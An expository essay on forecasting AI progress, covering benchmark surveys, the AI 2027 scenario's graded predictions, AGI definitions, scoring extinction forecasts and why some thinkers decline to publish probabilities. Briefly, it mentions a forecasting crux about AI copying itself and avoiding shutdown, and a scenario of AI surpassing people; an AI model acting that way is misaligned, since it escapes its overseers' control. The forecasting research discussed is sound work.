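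Respondents who expected such machines by 2030 scored lower on the benchmark questions than those who expected them later, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.39). The averages were −0.014 and +0.059, on a scale where higher is better.

AI Digest repeated the survey for 2026. It closed on 25 January, and the questions cover the state of AI at the end of December, so there are no final scores yet. Lifland, who announced it in *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* (2026), took part in the 2025 survey while also being in charge of resolving its questions and choosing how to score them, so he kept his own place on the leaderboard anonymous. Three of his colleagues who shared their results came 10th, 16th and 41st of 413.

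Cotra wrote in *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) that one of her forecasts for the year had seemed clearly too low by early March. The forecast was for METR's time horizon, the length of task that an AI model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person needs. The longest reported horizon was just under five hours in January. Her median for December was 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than 15 hours.

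### The expert panel

The Forecasting Research Institute also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which surveys AI scientists, economists, industry leaders, policy researchers, superforecasters and members of the public every month. Its advantage is that it surveys a selected group repeatedly, whereas AI Digest accepted anyone who chose to take part. Most of its questions concern 2030 or 2040. A few concern 2026, and some of the forecast values have already been reached.

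Between 20 November and 20 December 2025, the panel forecast the best score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of programming problems. The median expert predicted 14% for 2026 and 33% for the end of 2030. The institute reported in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% within a few weeks, and concluded that the median expert was "substantially underestimating" progress.

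A reader replied that the hard section contained only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 had solved five of them. When the panel made its forecasts, the four best models had each solved one problem, but together they had solved three different ones, so GPT-5.2 added only two to the total. With so few problems, chance matters a great deal. If the 15 were a random sample of similar problems, solving five would be consistent with a true success rate from about 15% to 58%.

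The institute's question also counts the highest score on any version of the problem set, which changes over time. A lucky result on one version therefore counts even if the next result is lower. Panellists who judged the models' ability correctly but didn't allow for this would have forecast too low a score.

In spring 2026 the panel forecast a stricter version of METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time. The best model stood at 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. The median forecast for the end of the year was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos to its chart at 3.1 hours. This was already above the public's forecast for December and, as the institute noted in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their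 AI Timelines* (2026), about what the experts and superforecasters had expected.

A median forecast should be too low about half the time, so the record could have passed it by December without any mistake by the panel. Reaching it seven months early is stronger evidence that the panel was too cautious. But as with the Metaculus date questions that Dillon reviewed, interim results are biased towards showing that people underestimate AI, because a forecast can prove too low before the deadline but can't prove too high until then.

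The institute has said it looks forward to identifying the panel's most accurate forecasters, but it doesn't appear to have published an accuracy report yet. Such a report could also show whether experts still do better than superforecasters on AI. In late 2025 the two groups mostly agreed, and where they differed the experts tended to expect more progress, as they had in 2022. But on METR's time horizon measure, the median superforecaster expected AI to succeed at eight-hour tasks 80% of the time by 2028, two years earlier than the median expert.

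### Grading the AI 2027 scenario

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a story in which AI takes over programming and then AI research, and becomes far more capable than people by the end of 2027. The story included figures for specific dates. In February 2026 Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo, who both helped write *AI 2027*, published *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, which compared the story's figures for 2025 with what had happened.

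They expressed the result as a pace of progress, where 100% means that events happened as fast as in the scenario and 50% means half as fast. Their overall figure was about 65%. At that pace, events that the scenario placed at the start of 2027, 21 months after publication, would happen after about 32 months, in late 2027. Events it placed at the end of 2027 would happen in mid-2029.

Some of the scenario's individual predictions were close. It predicted annualised revenue of $18 billion for OpenAI, and the actual figure reached about $20 billion. The $500 billion valuation it predicted for June 2025 came in October. On SWE-bench Verified, it predicted that scores would rise from 72% to 85% by the middle of 2025, but the best score was 74.5%, a gain about a fifth as large as predicted. The AI Digest respondents also overestimated progress on this benchmark.

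The overall figure depends heavily on how the authors combined the results for their 15 predictions, seven of which were about computing power. They averaged within each category first, so that computing power wouldn't dominate, and got 58% to 66% depending on the method. Counting every prediction equally would have given a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. Their reason for averaging by category was that computing power is a weaker guide to the pace of AI than direct measures of what AI can do. But they were grading a scenario they had written themselves, and another reasonable choice would have put actual events much closer to it.

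The prediction for METR's 80% time horizon is unclear because the graph published with the scenario contained an error. Progress was at 66% of the predicted pace when measured against that graph, but at 104% when measured against a typical run of the underlying model that matched the scenario's timing.

The grade for "uplift", which is how much AI speeds up AI research, has a different problem, because it mostly reflects a correction to the starting estimate. The authors lowered their estimate for early 2025, partly because a METR trial published after the scenario found that AI tools had slowed experienced programmers down. Their estimate for late 2025 was then about the same as their original estimate for early 2025. On the AI Futures Project's blog, they said that there had definitely been progress during the year and that the grade was arguably too harsh.

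In a later comment on the blog Second Thoughts, one of the scenario's authors wrote that revenue was further ahead of the predictions than when they were graded, and that the valuation now looked roughly on track.

A pace of progress isn't a proper score, because the scenario gives one path and no probabilities. Someone nearly certain of 85% on SWE-bench Verified would get the same grade as someone who thought any score from 70% to 95% was plausible. Averaging also lets opposite errors cancel, so if one measure moved at 30% of the predicted pace and another at 170%, the scenario would get a perfect 100%. If readers treat a higher pace as a better result, the surest way to do well is to predict very little progress.

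Lifland and Kokotajlo instead use the 65% figure to forecast. Their method is to write a detailed scenario, wait, and then stretch or compress the rest of it to match what has happened. The figure is useful for this provided that whatever slowed the first year also slows the later ones. Their model suggests that progress will slow further before AI begins to speed up its own development, so they moved the scenario's 2027 events to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

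They also went through the scenario's descriptions of 2025 sentence by sentence and judged most of them to be on pace. Several were easy predictions. For example, they said the passage on how companies train models to follow written rules was already true when they published it. In the scenario, the leading company was three to nine months ahead of its rivals, but they found that the real lead was two months at most.

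The annual State of AI Report (2026) grades its own predictions as hits, partial hits or misses. Of 69 predictions from 2018 to 2025, 33 were hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses, which is a hit rate of 48%, or 57% if a partial hit counts as half. Because the predictions have no probabilities attached, the hit rate alone doesn't show how good they were. A rate of 48% would be impressive for events that most people thought 20% likely but poor for events they thought 80% likely, and the report notes that its predictions favour unlikely events.

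### Many forecasters, few outcomes

The two contests Steinhardt graded, the tournament and the AI Digest survey together supply only 20 outcomes on AI, while a calibration chart needs several hundred. Steinhardt's contests account for six, the tournament's main comparison on AI for four, and the survey for ten. Six of the 20 concern MATH and MMLU. More than 400 people answered the survey and 169 took part in the tournament, but extra respondents only give a more precise picture of what people expected. More outcomes are needed to show whether those expectations are reliable.

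The outcomes also share causes, as those of Metaculus's AI questions do. Epoch AI notes that models that score high on one of the survey's five benchmarks tend to score high on the others, perhaps because all five reflect the same general ability. If the scores on any two of the 20 outcomes had a correlation of 0.1, the 20 would provide about as much information as seven independent outcomes. Respondents who expected a high score on one benchmark also tended to expect high scores on the others, so one year of surprisingly fast or slow progress can make the same people look right or wrong about nearly everything.

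Most of the results are medians. The AI Digest figure is the median of each respondent's own median, so it leaves out both how uncertain people were and how much they disagreed. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that uncertainty and disagreement each account for about half of the total variation in its forecasts. An accurate median doesn't show whether people gave the right answer a sensible probability. Steinhardt's percentiles and the survey's 80% intervals give some idea of this, but only for a small share of the forecasters.

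These forecasters were not a random sample either. The AI Digest survey drew on readers of AI newsletters. Of its 421 respondents, 317 answered the question on revenue, and only 111 gave a usable interval for it. The tournament and the panel recruited people by reputation or past accuracy, but those people still had to agree to spend months on forecasting. The scores therefore exclude researchers who declined to take part because they thought the exercise pointless.

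*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review from the research organisation RAND, lists the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses. More benchmark questions would help only to a limited extent, because AI can reach the top scores on a benchmark within two years of its release. Forecasters then have to start again on a new benchmark, with no trend to extend.

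## Forecasts that cannot be scored yet

One question on Metaculus is whether humans will be extinct five years after the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI). In late October 2026, a crowd of 168 forecasters put the chance at 1%. Nobody can yet tell how good that forecast is, because people disagree about what would count as AGI, the five years may not begin for decades, and if humans do go extinct, no one will be left to score the forecast.

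### Defining general AI

Metaculus's two main questions about general AI replace the concept with a list of tests. An early version of the weaker question, Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised, tested*, requires a single system to do four things that a typical college-educated person could do easily:

- reliably pass a Turing test, in which judges try to tell a machine from a person by typed conversation, of the kind that would win the Loebner Silver Prize
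- score at least 90% on a robust set of Winograd schemas, which are puzzles about what a pronoun refers to
- match the 75th percentile of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, the US college entrance exam, working from images of the pages and with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data
- learn the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge and explore all 24 rooms after less than 100 hours of play

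The system must also be unified, so developers can't meet the criteria by joining four specialised programs. For example, it should be able to explain its reasoning on an SAT problem.

Matthew Barnett wrote the stronger question in 2020. It requires a single system to pass a two-hour Turing test in which judges can also send images and audio, and to use a robot to assemble a model Ferrari from the instructions. The system must also average 90% on MMLU, with at least 75% in every subject, and solve 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems on the first attempt.

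These lists still left gaps. Jotto999 wrote in 2022 that "major ambiguities" could have kept Metaculus's AGI question from ever resolving, and credited Barnett with proposing ways to clarify them. The Turing test is the largest difficulty. Nobody ever won the Loebner silver, and the contest last took place in 2019. Metaculus administrators read the old transcripts and concluded that the test needs well-informed judges who are trying to expose the machine. Such judges could ask a chatbot for something its developer forbids, and it would fail for reasons unrelated to its intelligence. The problem with the SAT condition is that a model trained on much of the web has probably seen more than ten SAT exams, and developers rarely publish their training data.

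A separate Metaculus question shows how much detail a Turing test needs. For the AI to pass, at least half the judges must rate it as more human than at least a fifth of the human participants, who are all trying to make it fail. Administrators still have to decide whether the test was well designed.

In February 2026 Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, wrote that AI models had met every test in the weaker question except the Atari game, according to Blockchain News. But the question requires one system to pass all four tests, and the Blockchain News article counts passes by different models, including GPT-3 and GPT-4. Its claim that GPT-4 passed the Turing test is also inferred from the model's general fluency. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)*, a 2023 post, called this test the hardest of the four because it is the only one with opponents. Newer models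 might well pass all four, but somebody has to run the tests, and AI companies have little to gain from the Atari one, which requires exploring every room of a 1984 video game.

Both questions were still open in late October, with median dates of September 2027 for the weaker and November 2030 for the stronger. On the weaker one, the crowd put a quarter of its probability on dates before 23 September 2026, which had already passed. This could be reasonable, because the answer is the date when someone first publicly described a qualifying system, even if the ruling comes much later. Some of that probability may come from old forecasts that nobody has revised.

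A system could pass all of Barnett's tests and still disappoint people who expected AGI. Manifold has a small market on that possibility, *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?*, which stood at 76% in April 2026. Its creator will resolve it based on whether they feel comfortable calling the winning system AGI, so the result depends on the kind of judgement that the tests were meant to replace.

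A forecast can depend more on how the event is defined than on who makes the forecast. Sarma and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which AI researchers gave a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of labour. Many readers would treat these as the same event. *If you're forecasting AI progress or asking someone about their timelines* lists further choices that the word AGI leaves open, such as whether a date refers to when a system becomes feasible or to when somebody builds it, and whether it assumes that no catastrophe happens first.

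### Whether people would know it when they saw it

Jotto999 had heard several people say that ambiguity wouldn't matter, because everyone would recognise general AI when it arrived. He replied: "No we won't."

OpenAI launched its model GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, ended a press briefing with the words "Welcome to the AGI era", according to Goldstuck's *AI is now superior to humans*. When reporters pressed him, Brockman called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept" and said they could decide for themselves whether Astra qualified, though he personally thought it did. OpenAI's launch page didn't call the model AGI.

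The best-known evidence was Astra's result on ARC-AGI-3, a test of how efficiently AI learns to handle unfamiliar puzzle environments. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* gives two scores, 99.9% with software adapted to OpenAI's model and 62.7% with the standard software. The head of the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, called Astra the best model the foundation had tested. The foundation said that even a near-perfect score wouldn't prove AGI, because closed puzzles don't capture the open-ended complexity of the real world.

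OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...". Astra scored 59.3% on a test of professional tasks in real software and 41.4% on a test of automation. Goldstuck gives no human scores for comparison, so these figures don't show whether Astra met the charter's definition either.

People with access to the same results therefore disagreed about whether AGI had arrived. A forecast needs a date, and people could argue over that date for years, even if, as some might argue, Astra isn't AGI and AGI will be obvious once machines do most jobs. Brockman himself expected people to place the creation of AGI at "about this time" only when they looked back a couple of years later. Someone who had given a 90% chance to AGI by the end of 2026 would have a Brier score of 0.01 if Brockman decided whether it had arrived and 0.81 if a sceptic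 did.

Experts have also been wrong about which achievements would require general intelligence. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Will We Know Artificial General Intelligence When We See It?*, the chess computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 but lacked the general intelligence to play checkers.

Even narrow predictions can be less clear than they seem. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra predicted that AI wouldn't get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. That summer, amid reports of AI systems proving theorems, she concluded that the prediction had clearly failed. She later explained on Planned Obsolescence that when she checked, the result was more ambiguous than she had assumed.

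One way to avoid the dispute is to forecast what people will say. Metaculus asked whether OpenAI would claim, within 30 days of releasing GPT-5, that the model was AGI, and the question resolved No. Such questions are easy to settle, but they measure a company's announcements as much as its technology.

### From three years to thirty

A precise definition would still leave forecasters waiting for the answer. Many people therefore want to judge long-run forecasts by their authors' short-run records. The inference has three premises:

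1. A good record on short-run questions shows skill rather than luck.
2. The same skill helps on questions that are decades away.
3. Enough of it survives over that distance to separate good forecasters from bad ones.

Tetlock's tournaments support the claim about skill in forecasting world events, but the published contests on AI include too few independent outcomes to show much about individual forecasters.

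It is also doubtful that the same skill helps in forecasting the long-run future of AI. Superforecasters usually start from a base rate and adjust it slightly. Scott Alexander, writing on Astral Codex Ten after talking to staff at the Forecasting Research Institute, suggested that this may work less well for AI than reasoning from a big idea, such as the steady gains from larger models. If so, selecting forecasters by their record on elections would favour the wrong habits. Some experts instead think forecasters made one large, correlated error about AI between 2022 and 2026, and expect their results to return to normal.

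Almost nothing is known about how much forecasting skill remains beyond the first year. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* describes a 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues, in which superforecasters distinguished events that would happen from those that wouldn't as reliably 300 days ahead as ordinary forecasters did 60 days ahead. But thirty years is about 36 times as long as 300 days. Alexander knew of only one encouraging study of 25-year forecasts. He described an experiment that wouldn't take decades, in which researchers would remove all knowledge of recent events from an AI and ask it to forecast them.

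Jotto999 made a more modest argument for short-run tests. Everyone may be guessing about events 30 years away, including people who are well calibrated on three-year questions about AI. But if anyone does better than guessing, it is more likely to be one of those well-calibrated people, so people who do badly on the three-year questions have no good claim to be trusted on 30-year ones.

Jotto999's argument applies even to a geologist who is right that a fault will rupture within a century but doesn't know the year. She can still be calibrated over three years by giving a low probability to a rupture in that time. Calibration only requires her to know how uncertain she is, and someone who can't judge that over three years is unlikely to manage it over thirty. The argument is therefore a good reason to discount badly calibrated forecasters, but a poor way to choose among the others, because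 good calibration doesn't require insight into the subject.

### The near-zero correlation of 2022

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 collected short-run and long-run forecasts from the same people. After 38 short-run questions had resolved, the Forecasting Research Institute compared each participant's accuracy with their estimates of various risks to humanity by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

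So neither side of the debate about AI risk can cite the tournament as evidence that the better forecasters share its view.

The institute's finding leaves open whether short-run skill helps over the long run. The institute correlated people's short-run accuracy with the size of their risk estimates, because it can't know how accurate those estimates are. Suppose the best estimate of some risk is 5%. Four forecasters with good short-run records say 4%, 5%, 5% and 6%, while four with poor records say 1%, 1%, 9% and 9%. Both groups average 5%, so short-run accuracy has no correlation with the size of the estimate, even though the first group is much closer to the best estimate.

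Luck could also have hidden a real relationship. With 169 participants, a correlation has to reach about 0.15 to be statistically significant. If luck caused three quarters of the variation in short-run scores, a true correlation of 0.3 would appear as only 0.15. Few of the 38 questions were about AI, so the scores are weak evidence of skill at forecasting AI.

The Forecasting Research Institute plans to compare participants' accuracy in 2024, 2030 and 2050, according to its *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. This would directly test whether skill carries over, since outcomes will be available at each date.

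### Tournaments on nearer milestones

In April 2026 Sarma and colleagues proposed frequent tournaments on AI milestones six to 24 months away, modelled on the IARPA tournament that produced the superforecasters. Organisers would use standard question formats and track how well machine-learning researchers, superforecasters and prediction markets did. They would turn the results into "credibility weights", so that forecasters with better records would count for more in longer-range forecasts.

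This would address the shortage of scored forecasts about AI, but slowly. With 60 independent questions a year, a tournament would take almost six years to reach the roughly 350 needed to detect a small advantage over the market. Sarma and colleagues note that some leaders of AI companies expect AGI within one to four years, and accept that most of their proposed research would come too late if those leaders are right.

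The weights would also rest on the unproven assumption that skill on short-range questions carries over to long-range ones. Sarma and colleagues call extending the weights this way an open problem, and warn that someone may be well calibrated on a benchmark score due next year but badly calibrated on the arrival of human-level AI. They also cite an analysis of 95 past predictions about when AI would arrive, in which experts' predictions were indistinguishable from those of non-experts and from earlier predictions that had failed.

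### When only survivors can keep score

Scoring cannot encourage honest forecasts of human extinction, even if a platform defines the question perfectly and waits long enough to resolve it. Suppose a forecaster believes that humanity has a 20% chance of dying out by 2100. If people survive, her Brier score will be 0.04 if she reported 20% and a perfect 0 if she reported 0%. If people die out, nobody will calculate a score, so she does best by reporting 0% whatever she believes. Metaculus's forecast of extinction is 1%, but scoring gives forecasters no reason to report a higher figure even if they believe it.

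Catastrophes that leave survivors can be almost as hard to score. In a 2023 study of disagreements about AI, the Forecasting Research Institute defined existential catastrophe to include an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation. A collapse qualified only if world output stayed below $1 trillion a year, or the population stayed below one million, for at least a million years.

If people are still thriving in 2100, that won't prove the warnings were wrong either, because warnings can lead people to reduce a danger. Six of the worried participants in the 2023 study lowered their risk estimates during the project. Three of them said this was because policymakers and the public had begun to pay more attention to the risk after the release of GPT-4.

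### Predicting other forecasters

**Reciprocal scoring** replaces the unknown outcome with another group's forecast. Suppose organisers divide careful forecasters into two groups that can't communicate. Each person predicts the other group's median forecast, and her penalty is the squared difference between her prediction and that median. The organisers can calculate the penalty as soon as everyone has answered.

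Each person's incentive to be honest depends on what they expect of the others. If Hana thinks the evidence supports a 5% risk, and believes that the other group is competent, has seen the same evidence and will report honestly, then 5% is also her best prediction of the group's median forecast. To predict it well, she has to study the evidence herself. Nobody therefore gains by answering dishonestly while everyone else is honest.

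Other answers are just as stable, because the score doesn't depend on the true risk. If everyone expects the other group to say 1%, then 1% earns a perfect score even when the real risk is 10%. Someone who discovers the error and reports 10% receives a penalty of 0.0081. Reciprocal scoring can discourage careless or eccentric answers, but it doesn't penalize errors that everyone shares.

A shared mistake could be very large. In a public survey connected with the 2022 tournament, people's estimates of extinction risk were about a million times lower when they answered in odds, such as "1 in 1,000", than when they answered in percentages. If every forecaster answered in percentages, reciprocal scoring would reward people for predicting the effect of the percentage format. An employee of the institute thought the format had probably affected tournament participants less, since they had more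 experience with probabilities, but the institute hadn't tested this.

The tournament used a form of the method, paying bonuses to participants who wrote persuasive arguments and accurately predicted other people's forecasts. The participants who best predicted others' forecasts gave lower probabilities of catastrophe and extinction from every source.

This might mean that the lower estimates are better, but there is a simpler explanation. People often assume that others think much as they do, so those with typical views tend to predict the typical view best. The median expert put the risk of human extinction by 2100 at 6% and the median superforecaster at 1%. An estimate can't be more than 6 points below either median, but it can be 30 points above, so the people furthest from the medians were mostly those with high estimates.

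### Letting a panel decide later

Organisers can also let named people settle a question later. One question in the 2022 tournament was whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI existed. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. The answer should be easy to establish, but forecasters have to predict Bostrom's standards as well as progress in AI.

The Forecasting Research Institute uses a larger group, its expert panel, for the same purpose. In 2025 panellists read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, does years of research in days or weeks, outcompetes any human software engineer and develops new cures for cancer. Panellists then predicted what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario in December 2030 as the closest match to reality. The average expert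 predicted that 23% would choose rapid progress and 28% would choose slow progress.

When the institute published the results in November 2025, its report said that the average expert saw a 23% chance of the rapid scenario. Readers pointed out that the panellists had predicted shares of a vote, which are not probabilities. For example, a candidate expected to win 55% of the vote may have a 90% chance of winning the election.

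An example with two imaginary experts shows how much the wording matters. One is certain that 23% of the panel will choose the rapid scenario. The other thinks there is a 23% chance that everybody will choose it and a 77% chance that nobody will. Both expect an average share of 23%, but the first gives rapid progress no chance of winning the vote, while the second gives it a 23% chance. A reader can't tell from an average of 23% which expert is more typical of the panel.

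The original wording also treated the scenario closest to what happens as a full description of it. Panellists might choose the rapid scenario if AI cured cancers and replaced software engineers but wrote mediocre novels, even though part of the scenario hadn't happened. The institute corrected its report, which now describes the 23% as the share of panellists that the average expert expects to choose the rapid scenario.

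### Short-run questions that would change long-run views

The 2023 study was designed to find out which events before 2030 would change people's views of the risk that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100. Eleven people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, spent eight weeks reading, arguing and looking for "cruxes", questions whose answers would change their minds. The worried group's median estimate of that risk went from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' from 0.10% to 0.12%.

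A worried participant might start with a 25% estimate of catastrophe and consider a possible crux. She sees a 20% chance of an outcome that would lower her estimate to 6.2%, and an 80% chance of one that would raise it to 29.7%. For at least half the people in each group, the best crux was about this informative. By the institute's measure, learning its outcome was at least 5 to 10% as informative as learning whether the catastrophe would happen.

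One of the best cruxes for bringing the two sides together was whether METR or a similar organisation would find that AI had dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The institute calculated that learning the answer would, on average, narrow the gap between a typical worried participant and a typical sceptic from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, or by about 5%. A question can be expected to narrow the gap only if the two sides also disagree about the short-run event, so that the answer surprises one side more than the other.

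Progress in many AI abilities and the near-term economic effects of AI were not strong cruxes. Both groups thought it about 90% likely that AI would exceed human performance in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100. They disagreed about what would happen after that, including whether AI systems would develop dangerous goals and how well society would respond. Tournaments on benchmark scores would therefore leave most of the disagreement about risk unresolved, even if they identified the best forecasters of AI progress.

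The groups' forecasts were closer when the question covered a longer period and a wider range of harms. The sceptics put the chance of severe harm from AI within a thousand years at 30%, and the worried group at 40%. But the worried group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450.

Most of the study's short-run questions resolve in 2030, when the institute will be able to see which group forecast better. The institute has not settled how much that result should change anyone's trust in that group's forecasts for 2100.

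## Reasons for not publishing probabilities

Some of the best-known people in the debate about AI won't give a date for general AI, or won't put a number on the chance that it kills everyone. Their arguments support different kinds of refusal. A person can decline to form a probability, even in private. She can form one but not state it, as a doctor may keep a guess about survival from a patient who hasn't asked. Or she can state it on a podcast but never enter it anywhere that would score it.

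### Yudkowsky on naming years

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, estimated when AI would match people, based on the computing power it might take to train a network the size of a brain. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, she gave "transformative AI" a 10% chance by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Yudkowsky (2021) attacked the method through an imaginary dialogue with its defenders.

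In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, a character presses Yudkowsky for his own dates, and he calls naming particular years "a cognitively harmful sort of activity". He says he has avoided turning his intuitions into probabilities because he fears that "my verbalized probabilities will be stupider than my intuitions". He has also found that dates are "not great for one's mental health", and worries that other people cope with them less well than he does. He concedes that his behaviour seems to imply a median well before 2050.

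Yudkowsky's remark about mental health is a reason to keep a date private, but not to avoid estimating one. Jotto999 found the remark hard to reconcile with the rest of Yudkowsky's writing, which had told readers for years that they were doomed. A warning without a date may not be kinder, since a frightened reader can imagine disaster next year when a forecaster would have spread the probability over decades. Neither Yudkowsky nor Jotto999 offers evidence about how dates affect readers.

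The argument about thinking is a reason not to form a probability at all, let alone publish one. Yudkowsky illustrates it with a joke law under which the IQ needed to destroy the world falls by one point every 18 months. If destroying the world now takes an IQ of 200 and the smartest people have an IQ of 190, someone will be able to do it in 15 years. The 200 is made up, so the 15-year estimate is worthless, and Yudkowsky says that trying other made-up figures and widening the range can't fix the estimate. He would discard the calculation so that it couldn't influence anyone's judgement.

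The character representing Open Philanthropy replies that its forecast was a wide distribution, not a single date, but no choice of width is neutral. Another character argues that anyone who might be wrong should spread the probability more widely, and Yudkowsky asks him about a median 50,000 years from now, which is far more spread out than a median 30 years away. If the chance of AGI is the same every year, that median implies only about a 1.4% chance of AGI in the next thousand years, which few people would call a modest claim.

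Yudkowsky also says that someone whose model can produce a median such as 2050 should be able to make bold predictions about nearer events. But an actuary can give the median age at death of 40-year-old men without being able to say what will happen to any of them next year. She has mortality tables, though, and no comparable data exist for AGI. Yudkowsky's demand is therefore fair to people who claim to know how AI will develop, but less so to people who are only reporting how unsure they are.

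Yudkowsky hasn't abstained consistently. He gave the economist Bryan Caplan even odds on 2030, though not altogether seriously, according to Astral Codex Ten.

### Numbers from numbers

Yudkowsky had made the general argument 13 years earlier in *When (Not) to Use Probabilities* (2008). He accepts that the laws of probability govern all good reasoning but doubts that people should always try to apply them. Someone catching a ball, for example, does better to trust her eyes and hands than to calculate a probability distribution over where it will land. "Numbers should come from numbers", he writes, meaning from data or a calculation and not from a feeling.

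Yudkowsky's main example is a conference talk about the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator. The speaker estimated the chance of an error in the safety papers, and the chance that the collider would destroy the world if there was one. He put each at 1 in 1,000 or more, so the combined chance was at least one in a million. Yudkowsky accepted the argument that the papers might be wrong, but objected to the authority that the figures gave it. He also objected to the suggestion that more analysis could lower the figures, because any new paper could also be wrong. He would rather have debated a general rule, such as banning every physics experiment that nobody can prove safe.

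He admitted that this left him inconsistent. A lottery machine with a one-in-a-million chance of destroying the world would have alarmed him more than the collider did, yet he didn't believe he could make a million statements as secure as "the collider is safe" and be wrong only once. He preferred to remain inconsistent until he saw a way to become more accurate, not just more consistent.

The comparison with catching a ball is weaker than it looks. A fielder's intuitions are good because she has watched thousands of balls land, each within seconds. Nobody has watched AGI arrive, so an intuition about its date has had no such practice, and putting it into words may lose little.

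Yudkowsky's essay also describes a way around the problem of putting feelings into words. He imagines offering someone a choice between $10,000 if the ball lands in a certain square and $10,000 if a die comes up six. If she picks the ball, she is treating its chance as more than one in six. A few such choices at different odds would pin down a probability without her having to name one. The same method would work for "AGI by 2035", with a draw from a pack of cards in place of the die.

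### Whether practice helps

Jotto999 replied that Yudkowsky would get better at stating probabilities with practice, "as Tetlock found". The evidence for this is mixed.

The best evidence that training improves forecasts comes from the Good Judgment Project's randomised trial of its one-hour course. Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016) report in *Developing Expert Political Judgment* that the trained forecasters' Brier scores were 6 to 11% better than the control group's in each of four years. An improvement of that size would lower a score of 0.20 to about 0.18 or 0.19. But participants chose which questions to answer and when. Hauenstein and colleagues (2024) argue in *Rethinking the Role of Teams and Training in Geopolitical Forecasting* that uncontrolled differences in method affect the conclusions about training.

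Experiments on feedback alone are more discouraging. *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* cites work from 1994 and 2025 as showing that neither learning the outcomes nor being paid by a proper scoring rule improves calibration. In its own experiment, novices classified blood cells and learned the right answer after each of their first 100 judgements. A better Brier score in the final test raised their chance of a $4 bonus. Except for the group that had seen the cautious AI, they classified nearly 3 percentage points more of the cells correctly but became no better calibrated.

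Instruction therefore seems to improve calibration more than learning the outcomes of one's forecasts does, and a forecasting website mainly provides outcomes. Questions about AI also take months to resolve, so feedback comes far more slowly than in the laboratory. Yudkowsky might therefore have spent years on Metaculus without becoming better calibrated.

He would still have had a record that others could have used to recalibrate his forecasts. He could also test his claim that his spoken probabilities are worse than his intuitions by answering 200 short-run questions twice, once by naming a number and once by choosing between gambles, and comparing the scores. Jotto999 asked how he expected to know whether his intuitions were any good without testing them, and the essay and the dialogue contain no answer.

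### What a number adds to a word

People who decline to give a probability usually describe the risk in words instead. In July 2025 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, told the podcaster Lex Fridman that he had no figure for the chance of doom, because a figure would imply a precision that didn't exist. He said the risk was definitely above zero and probably not negligible. In the same interview he put the chance of AGI by 2030 at about 50%, so he objected only to giving a number for doom, not to forecasting in general.

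In Astral Codex Ten's *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*, Scott Alexander argues that words such as "unlikely" express the same kind of estimate as a numerical probability, but less clearly. If an expert says that people are "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to reach Mars by 2050, space agencies have to guess whether she means something like 5% or 25%, and they might act differently on each. In *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, Hickman (2024) cites a survey in which 23 NATO officers put percentages on common phrases, as evidence that people read the same words very differently.

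One possible objection to publishing a percentage is that it is falsely precise and its last digit is noise. Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018) tested this in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, using 888,328 forecasts from the Good Judgment tournaments. They rounded the forecasts into the few broad categories that phrases such as "likely" stand for, and scored them again. Rounding consistently made the forecasts less accurate, even with the categories recommended to US intelligence analysts. The loss wasn't confined to extreme probabilities or to questions about the near future.

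Suppose a calibrated forecaster uses every probability equally often. Dividing the probabilities into k equal categories and replacing each forecast with the middle of its category worsens her Brier score by 1/(12k²) on average.

| Vocabulary | Average loss on the Brier score |
|---|---|
| 2 words ("likely", "unlikely") | 0.021 |
| 3 words | 0.009 |
| 7 words | 0.002 |
| 10 steps of 10 points | 0.001 |

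Replacing probabilities with seven verbal categories loses little accuracy on average, but the loss is much greater for rare events under the log score. If an event has a 1% chance and the lowest category stands for about 7%, the expected log loss rises from 0.056 to 0.100. Most extinction forecasts are in this range. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the median AI expert gave extinction from AI by 2100 a 3% chance and the median superforecaster gave it 0.38%. The verbal scale would probably have labelled both "very unlikely", hiding an eightfold difference.

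Friedman's result shows that forecasters on ordinary political questions knew more than a few words could express, but not that a number for AI doom contains any information. Alexander says that with superforecasters even the difference between 20% and 23% is informative. But detecting such a difference takes about 700 forecasts at that level, and nobody has made 700 comparable forecasts about the end of the world.

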